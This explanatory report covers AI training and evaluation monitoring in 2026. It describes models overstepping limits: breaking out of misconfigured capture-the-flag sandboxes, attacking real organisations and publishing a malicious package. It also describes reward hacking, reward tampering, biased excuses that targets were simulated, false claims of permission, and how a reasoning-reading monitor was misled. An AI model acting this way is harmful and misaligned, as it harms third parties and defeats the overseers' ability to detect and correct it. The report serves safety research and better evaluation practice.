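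They then built an agent that looks for the onset in the training log, which contains the prompts, answers, scores and grading criteria but not the clean scores. The agent compares early answers with late ones, proposes a shortcut that might explain the difference, and counts how often the shortcut appears at various steps. It narrows down the onset by repeatedly checking steps between one with few cases and one with many.

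The best version detected hacking in all six runs, and its estimates of when hacking began differed from the reference onset by an average of 20 steps. Most of the total error came from one run in which hacking grew slowly and the onset was hard to define. Claude Code, a general coding agent, also detected hacking in all six runs, but its average error ranged from 33 to 70 steps depending on which model it used. Judges that examined each step separately missed the hacking in three of the six runs. A rise in self-praising answers from a few to nearly all is obvious when steps are compared, even though any one of those answers may look harmless.

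All six runs in this comparison contained hacking, so the results do not give a false alarm rate. The agent compares early answers with later ones, so it is better at locating a hack that has spread than at giving an early warning.

In February 2026, while training Mythos Preview, Anthropic noticed the model writing notes to "the reviewer" in code comments, even on tasks that never mentioned one. The model also kept adding disclaimers to earn a reward meant to encourage honesty. Anthropic discarded three days of training, returned to a checkpoint from before the behaviour began, and changed the environments.

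### Keeping a probe accurate as the model changes

A probe fitted to one checkpoint can fail on the next even if the model still represents the same property. In the earlier two-number example, the probe had weights (2, 1) and a threshold of 4.5. The harmless mean (1, 0) scored 2 and the bad mean (3, 1) scored 7. If further training lowers the first number of every activation by 1.5, the means score −1 and 4. The two groups are as far apart as before, but most bad examples no longer reach the threshold.

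*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) reports this kind of failure in a model trained with a fixed probe. The average scores of harmful and harmless answers both fell until the probe flagged no harmful answers. A newly trained probe could still have separated the harmful answers from the harmless ones.

Moving the threshold would fix the example above, but it would not help if the activations rotated. If training turned every activation by 90 degrees, the harmless mean would become (0, 1) and the bad mean (−1, 3). The old probe would give both a score of 1.

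Drift can be fast. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026), probes that had matched the model fell to near-chance performance within 1,500 further training steps. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, tested probes on two small models after various updates. Fine-tuning reduced AUROC by at least 0.05 in 43% to 54% of cases, depending on the method, while compressing the weights did so in 1% to 3%. Probes for private information were the most fragile, and those related to refusals were the least.

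Small drops in AUROC again hid larger drops in recall at useful thresholds. For Duan's harmfulness probes, the median drop was only 0.024 in AUROC but ten percentage points in recall at a 1% false positive rate.

A developer can often repair the probe without new labels. The method is to run the same texts through the old and new checkpoints and learn a map that converts each new activation into the corresponding old one:

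x_old ≈ M x_new + c.

M is a matrix that can rotate and stretch the activations, and c is a vector that shifts them. The developer fits M and c to minimise the average squared error, then applies the map to each new activation before the old probe scores it. In the first example, M would leave the activation unchanged and c would be (1.5, 0). In the second, M would rotate the activation back by 90 degrees.

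This kind of map restored the probes in all nine cases in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, although rotation alone recovered about half of the loss. Realignment without labels also repaired all 111 cases that needed it in a set of Duan's tests. But those tests used ordinary fine-tuning, and a long reinforcement learning run may change a model more.

Realignment cannot help a probe detect a hack unlike any in its training data, which may well be why the biography probe had low recall during training. To check, a developer can run the new model's answers through both the old and new checkpoints. If the probe detects a hack in the old model's activations but not in the new one's, the activations have drifted. If it fails on both, it needs new labelled examples.

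Wong and colleagues tested a probe trained on hacks from three earlier runs. Its scores did not drift when they repeated those runs with the same seeds, but fell by an average of 0.32 on a scale from 0 to 1 when they used new seeds. Two runs with the same model and tasks can therefore differ enough that a probe calibrated on one should be checked before it is used on the other.

*What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning, recommends measuring general changes in the model's behaviour every 25 to 50 steps and shifts in its activations at every checkpoint. After realigning a probe, a developer should measure its false positive rate on trusted harmless runs and its recall on known hacks, because the map used to realign it may fit ordinary text well but still distort the rarer activations that matter.

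### Anthropic's changes to its training environments

Anthropic tries to keep the model's reasoning out of the reward, but it has repeatedly failed. In April 2026, Anthropic disclosed that a technical error had let reward code read the reasoning in about 8% of Mythos Preview's training episodes. The error was confined to computer use, office tasks and a small set of science and engineering environments. It had also affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

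The August Risk Report, quoted by thezvi, gives new estimates: 5.1% of episodes for Mythos Preview, 2.7% for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, 1.4% for Opus 4.7, and less than 0.3% for Opus 4.6 and 4.8. These figures count only episodes that Anthropic trained on, which may be why the Mythos Preview figure is lower than in April. They are also lower bounds. Anthropic had several times believed it had removed almost all the leaks, and then found more.

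According to thezvi, Anthropic believes the leaks made Mythos Preview's reasoning substantially less useful for monitoring. In April, the company had said only that some effect was plausible. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* argues that Anthropic should have reworked its process after an earlier, smaller leak in Opus 4.6. That seems right, since a basic check could have caught many such errors. A developer can put a unique marker in the reasoning and confirm that it never appears in the grader's input. According to a news report on Webull, new controls are meant to bring the share below 0.1%.

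Faulty settings had accumulated and caused the leaks, and Anthropic was also producing environments faster than it could check them. In April it therefore stopped all changes to its production environments for about a month and rebuilt the system. It flagged more than 10% of the environments for problems such as reward hacks, broken tasks and faulty settings, and each had to pass a new review before returning to training.

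Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 real environments that monitoring or review had found to be hackable, to see how they would affect it. In simulations, the resulting model tried to break out of its sandbox, attacked other systems and tampered with its own reward. The same model before this training and several of Anthropic's public models behaved less badly. This is good evidence that a high concentration of hackable environments can cause serious misbehaviour elsewhere, but it does not show how much harm a few of them do in a normal training mix.

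After the unauthorised access incidents it disclosed in July, Anthropic paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. It then added a classifier similar to the one it had built for evaluations, which ends the task after an alarm.

Training complicates this design because ending a task can act as a penalty. If the blocked attempt stays in the group with a reward of 0, the model learns from the alarm. Dropping the attempt has the same effect as discarding it after the run. Anthropic says it modified the classifier to avoid giving the model an incentive to evade it, but does not explain how.

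By the end of August, most of the training had resumed. Some high-risk environments still needed a manual review, and others needed an updated version of the classifier.

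## Monitoring evaluations and searching old transcripts

The unauthorised access that led Anthropic to pause some of its training happened during evaluations, and nobody at the company noticed it at the time. Anthropic later found the cases by searching old transcripts. It then tested which monitors would have flagged them and tried to work out what the models had believed about the systems they attacked.

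### How the models reached real systems

The evaluations were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model tries to break into a fictional company's computers and retrieve a hidden piece of text, the "flag". Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that an outside company, Irregular, supplied the environments. Every prompt told the model that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left a connection open, and neither company knew. The prompts also set no limits on where the model could look for the flag. The models ran without the safeguards that Anthropic adds to its released models, which is normal in tests of hacking ability.

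| Model | Runs | What happened | What the model wrote about the outside systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early version of Opus 4.6 | 1 | It accidentally made its target unreachable, then entered another organisation's system | Part of the exercise |
| Opus 4.7 | 4 | It failed to find the flag, then attacked a real company with nearly the same name as the fictional one | Real, but apparently part of the exercise |
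| Internal research model | 1 | Its target shut down after 24 hours, and it entered an unrelated organisation's system | Simulated, until it recognised a real company and stopped |
| Mythos 5 | 1 | It published a malicious package in a public software registry, and 15 outside systems installed it | Simulated |

In three of the four incidents, the model turned to outside systems after failing to reach or solve its intended target. Each run involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work, so a monitor checking the runs live would have had plenty of time to alert someone.

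### A first search that missed part of the record

Anthropic began its review on July 23, 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment. Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations the same day and found three incidents the next day. The review covered 141,006 runs in which Anthropic believed Claude could have reached the internet. The company relied on AI agents to search the transcripts because there were so many and it had little time.

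The three incidents involved six runs, or about one in 23,500. Anthropic's usual checks on a sample could easily have missed them, because a random sample would have needed to include about 39% of all the runs to have a 95% chance of containing at least one of the six. Complaints from victims would not have helped much either, because the two organisations Anthropic had reached by the end of July had not detected the activity.

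The search also left out a set of transcripts from runs that turned out to have internet access. Anthropic noticed this in August, while gathering transcripts to share with METR. It scanned the missing set and found the fourth incident, which had happened in January. A better detector would not have found this incident in July, because no detector was run on those transcripts. Comparing a list of every evaluation run with a list of the runs searched might have revealed the gap immediately.

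The January run also contained an obvious warning sign. After making its target unreachable, the model tried to end the task, but a fault in Anthropic's test software prevented this. It tried to give up seven more times. A fixed rule to flag any run that continues after the agent asks to stop could have drawn attention to this one in January, without anyone having to judge whether the agent was misbehaving.

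### Searching 481 million transcripts

After finding the fourth incident, Anthropic widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. These included all transcripts from its Frontier Red Team, many evaluations unrelated to cybersecurity, training environments and the logs of subagents. A first stage filtered for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses and web addresses, and kept 9.2 million transcripts, or 1.9%. Claude reviewed these because people would have needed about 770,000 hours to read them at five minutes each. The search found no further incidents as severe.

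Each step could have missed something. The choice of transcripts excluded some evaluations, and presumably tests that other organisations ran on their own systems. The first filter could miss a run in which a script contacted an outside computer without any address appearing in the transcript, like the hidden connections that AgentSpy recorded. It would also discard most misbehaviour that stays inside the test environment, such as the agent's edits to the pricing test, which don't require internet access.

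Claude, as the second filter, could misread a transcript or accept a model's excuse for what it did. The search was also designed to find serious cases, so its result is weak evidence about milder ones. The search found all four known incidents again, which is a useful check, but by the method used earlier for small tests, four out of four supports only a lower bound of about 47% on recall. Even that figure is generous, because Anthropic already knew about the four incidents when it designed the search.

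### Replaying the incidents through monitors

Anthropic replayed the three July incidents to find out which of several monitors would have raised an alarm. The table shows the results. Percentages are the share of the model's actions or turns that a monitor flagged or would have blocked.

| Monitor | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.7 | Research model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New blocking monitors for evaluations | Caught | Caught | Caught |
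| Classifiers for harmful cyber requests, actions only | Over 40% | Over 40% | Over 40% |
| Claude Code auto mode | 66% | 55% | 7% |
| Offline monitor, with the model's reasoning | About 1% | About 50% during the attack | Caught |
| Offline monitor, without the reasoning | About 50% | Not reported | Missed |

Anthropic says the new blocking monitors catch this behaviour reliably but gives no rates. It built them in response to these incidents, so the replays mainly show that the monitors work on known cases.

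The cyber classifiers that Anthropic uses to stop people from misusing its public models would have ended all three sessions within the first 7,000 tokens, probably because the instructions described an attack exercise. They would stop harmless runs for the same reason, which makes them useless for this kind of evaluation. Even when Anthropic ignored the instructions and scored only the models' actions, the classifiers flagged many turns from before the models had reached the internet.

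Auto mode checks a coding agent's proposed actions and explains any block to the agent. After three blocks in a row, it prompts the user for a decision. In a small number of reruns, Opus 4.7 generally abandoned its attack after a block, while Mythos 5 often tried something similar and was blocked again. Anthropic thinks auto mode would have prevented harm in both cases. Auto mode blocked few of the research model's actions, perhaps because its instructions allow intended capture-the-flag work and the run looked like an ordinary exercise.

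The offline monitor had the most worrying result. Its first-stage judge reads the model's reasoning along with its actions. Mythos 5 kept writing that its surroundings were simulated, and the judge treated this as true and classified the actions as permitted. It flagged about 1% of them, similar to the April version's rate on ordinary internal traffic, so the run would hardly have stood out. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left the user's messages, tool calls and results, the rate rose to about 50%.

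With the research model, by contrast, the monitor caught the incident only because the model had identified the harm in its reasoning. Without that reasoning, the judge flagged nothing, possibly because the commands and their results did not make the harm clear. A developer could therefore have a judge read each trace with and without the reasoning, and raise an alarm if either version looks suspicious.

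That would cause more false alarms, and Anthropic reports no false positive rates for these replays. This gap is serious because a judge that reads only the commands from a hacking exercise might also flag half of the actions in a harmless run. Anthropic has added another offline classifier aimed at incidents like these and plans to make the main monitor harder to mislead.

More than one model gives persuasive but invalid excuses. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) studied a separate incident in UK AISI's tests, using simulated copies of the original evaluation. Mythos 5 often gave bad reasons for concluding that the people it was targeting were simulated. The researchers found similar results in other companies' models, though Mythos 5 was a particularly clear case, and they warn that such reasoning could make monitoring harder.

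### Rerunning the models from edited transcripts

A monitor's verdict does not explain why a model acted as it did. To investigate why, Anthropic cut the transcripts off at important points, edited the evidence the model saw, and had the model continue from there many times. If a model attacks only because it thinks its target is simulated, evidence that the target is real should make it stop.

Just before Mythos 5 committed to publishing the package, the researchers added technical clues that the systems were real. The share of reruns in which the model wrote that the systems might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it went ahead stayed at around 45%. Only an explicit statement that the computer was on the public internet stopped it from publishing the package by the original route. Even then, it looked for a simulated registry to use instead in 22% of reruns.

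Opus 4.7's behavior depended instead on whether it appeared to have permission. A record showing that the company had existed for years made no difference, because Opus 4.7 already thought the company was real.

| Edit to the Opus 4.7 transcript | Reruns in which it accessed the real company's site |
|---|---|
| None | 69% |
| Record of a long-established business | 67% |
| Notice on the site forbidding access | 23%, nearly all only reading |
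| Message from the user forbidding access | 0% |

The researchers also inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. Mythos 5 stopped in 90% of reruns when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in only 40% when it had taken three more turns since then. The other two models showed the same pattern. The models' own recent activity apparently weakened the effect of the reminder, so stating the rules once at the start of a run lasting many hours may not be enough.

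The research model had originally stopped by itself after recognising a real company. When Anthropic reran it from that point for up to ten actions, it stopped in only 5.5% of the reruns. If it had the same independent chance of stopping in every further ten actions, it would have had an even chance of stopping within about 120 actions. If its decisions were strongly correlated, it might have continued indefinitely. Anthropic does not know which is closer to the truth.

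This method does not depend on a model's account of itself, but the edited evidence and simulated tool results may look artificial. The model also continues from a transcript that already contains questionable actions, which could make further ones more likely. Comparisons between edits are therefore more reliable than any single percentage.

### Asking the models questions

Anthropic also paused the transcripts at many points and inserted a question from a person, such as whether the model's actions might affect real systems. Shortly after Mythos 5 decided to publish the package, it acknowledged a possible real-world effect in up to 88% of its answers. This fell to about 15% by action 250 and close to zero when it published the package, around action 1,400, even though the model had received more evidence by then that the systems were real.

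The wording of the question affected Mythos 5's answers. It acknowledged possible harm in 13% of ordinary answers, but in 27% when Anthropic described the answer as a private note that the operators would not read. When it admitted some risk and the researchers asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the admission in 56% of cases and stopped or limited its actions in only 7%. Some of these answers contradict each other, so they cannot all be honest reports of one stable belief.

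In 75% of its answers, Opus 4.7 said that it had permission. When asked who had granted the permission and whether it covered a real company's system, the model always conceded that it did not have permission. A monitor that accepted the first answer would have been misled, but a single follow-up question was enough to get the correct answer.

In a separate test, fresh copies of Mythos 5 read each tool result from the incident on its own and judged 79% of them to be signs of a real system. In the original run, the model clearly described the evidence that way for only about 1% of its actions. These figures are not quite comparable, because the fresh copies had to answer the question and the original model could ignore it. But the original model called its surroundings simulated in 72% of cases, so the contrast is still very large. For the research model, the corresponding figures were 66%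 and 31% while it was actively trying to work out whether the internet was real.

### Reading the activations

If a model writes that its surroundings are simulated while its activations indicate doubt, its written reasoning may not reflect everything it represents. Anthropic looked for such mismatches with two tools. The natural language autoencoder, described earlier, turns an activation into a short text. The template lens measures how closely an activation resembles the average activation before a particular word in a large collection of text. A high score for "perhaps" suggests that the model is in a state that often precedes that word.

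The researchers applied the template lens to sentences in which Mythos 5 called its environment simulated. Words of uncertainty scored high at 11.6% of token positions, compared with 8.2% in a matched set of control sentences. All the tokens came from one run, so they are far from independent, which makes the difference of 3.4 percentage points hard to interpret.

They then examined the 234 actions for which the model's text explicitly referred to a simulation. For 44 of these (19%), the autoencoder's descriptions referred to something as real, a possibility the surrounding text did not mention. In one case, the model wrote that it was on a simulated payment page, while the description referred to a real one.

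The autoencoder also produced descriptions of a model making excuses. Anthropic counted an answer only if at least ten tokens carried this signal in at least three of five repeated readings. Of 2,430 answers in which Mythos 5 called its actions harmless, 103 (4%) met this threshold. So did 10 of the 210 answers examined in which the research model said it would not attack a real target but continued anyway.

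Anthropic calls this evidence weak and inconclusive on its own, with good reason. The autoencoder can produce made-up details, and the template lens scores only single words. Descriptions such as "building a justification for continuing" may also just summarise the visible text, since the model was writing an argument for why its surroundings were simulated and would probably have continued.

Anthropic also does not report how often the autoencoder describes things as real when a model is in a simulation and correctly says so. That rate would be a useful comparison, because an activation could represent how real a genuine payment page looks even if the model had concluded that the page was fake. Anthropic found no reliable sign of excuses in answers where the research model accepted that the targets were real and stopped. But if these were the 15 remaining answers in which the model said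 it would not attack, Anthropic would have had a 48% chance of finding none even if excuses were as common in them as in the other answers.

### Withdrawing the July claim

In July, Anthropic wrote that the incidents were closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. It argued, based on the models' written reasoning, that they had attacked real systems because they believed the systems were simulated. On September 9, it withdrew the claim, saying it should have avoided such strong statements about belief "based solely on what Claude said it believed".

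Anthropic now attributes the incidents to two problems in the models as well as to the misconfiguration. One is biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue. The other is recklessness, a willingness to continue the task despite the risk of harm. Anthropic does not claim that Mythos 5 secretly knew the truth, and it found no evidence that the model was explicitly aware of misleading anyone.

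The reruns are good evidence that strong hints that the systems were real did not change what Mythos 5 did, but a model could behave this way either because it did not take the hints seriously or because it did not care about them. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat harmful behaviour as important evidence of an alignment failure even when the model's reasoning includes the claim that it is in a simulation, which evaluators can do without first settling what the model believed.

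In July, Anthropic was somewhat encouraged that its newest model, the internal research model, stopped when it recognised a real company. The reruns also make that result much less reassuring, because the model stopped in only 5.5% of them.

### Changes to evaluations

After the incidents, Anthropic paused outside cybersecurity tests of its unreleased models and briefly paused its own. On August 31, it announced the conditions for resuming them. Some of its most dangerous tests now run in stronger sandboxes, with the live classifier described earlier. Organisations that test unreleased models with reduced safeguards must commit to similar practices.

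The first is to check the isolation itself. In these incidents, the model was told in its prompt that there was no internet access, and a log of the intended settings would probably have shown the same. Anthropic now wants evaluators to verify the configuration before every evaluation and, by default, to let the environment connect only to the model's own interface. It also wants them to have the model look for weaknesses in the sandbox beforehand, under close supervision and without internet access. As a simple additional check, each run could try to contact an outside address before the model starts and save the result with the transcript.

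Agents often look for other routes when a target is offline, so Anthropic also asks evaluators to confirm that each challenge has a solution. A working way to give up would probably help too. When Anthropic changed the research model's instructions to let it end a broken task without penalty, the model did so in every rerun within four turns of finding that its target was gone.

Prompts should state which systems and actions are allowed, and phrase limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet," which still applies if a sandbox fault leaves the internet reachable. If the prompt instead says "You do not have internet access," the fault makes that statement false, which may lead the model to misinterpret what it finds.

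Anthropic also asks for a monitor that watches the model's reasoning, actions and network activity while the test runs. The monitor should be given the scope of the exercise, and if the model goes beyond it, the monitor should alert a person and end the run. Network records are particularly useful because they do not depend on how the model justifies its actions. They revealed UK AISI's incident in July. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) reports that the institute's security team noticed data leaving a test system through an anonymity network. The team then reviewed 122 runs of the same challenge and found ten in which an agent had acted against real people or organisations.

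A check for internet access would not have prevented that incident, because UK AISI had deliberately provided the access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) notes that providing it was then standard in the institute's cybersecurity tests but no longer is. UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how, by October, the institute had tightened its internet controls, introduced real-time monitoring and reconsidered how it designs its tests. It has since resumed most of its evaluations.

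Developers still need searchable transcripts when they monitor runs live. Anthropic found three incidents within a day because it had kept the records, but it missed a fourth because its list of relevant records was incomplete. Later reviewers need to be able to find every run by model, date, environment and network access, including runs that were supposedly offline. When Anthropic searched its recent internal evaluations for similar problems, it found sandbox faults that models had used, but none that had led to a compromise of outside systems.

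Developers can also turn old incidents into new tests. Anthropic's pre-release audits had not revealed the risk of misbehaviour this severe, so it added a simulated capture-the-flag task whose only solution lies outside the permitted scope. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after writing that the situation was simulated. Because they were right, it is hard to predict from this test what they would do on real systems.

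METR is independently investigating all four incidents. Its agreement with Anthropic provides wide access to transcripts and lets employees share confidential information. The initial term was eight weeks and could be extended, but METR had apparently published no findings by early December. The October review by Jurkovic and colleagues was separate and had much less access. METR (2026) reported in August that an initial scan of its own tests had found no evidence of agents hacking third parties, and promised a more detailed account.
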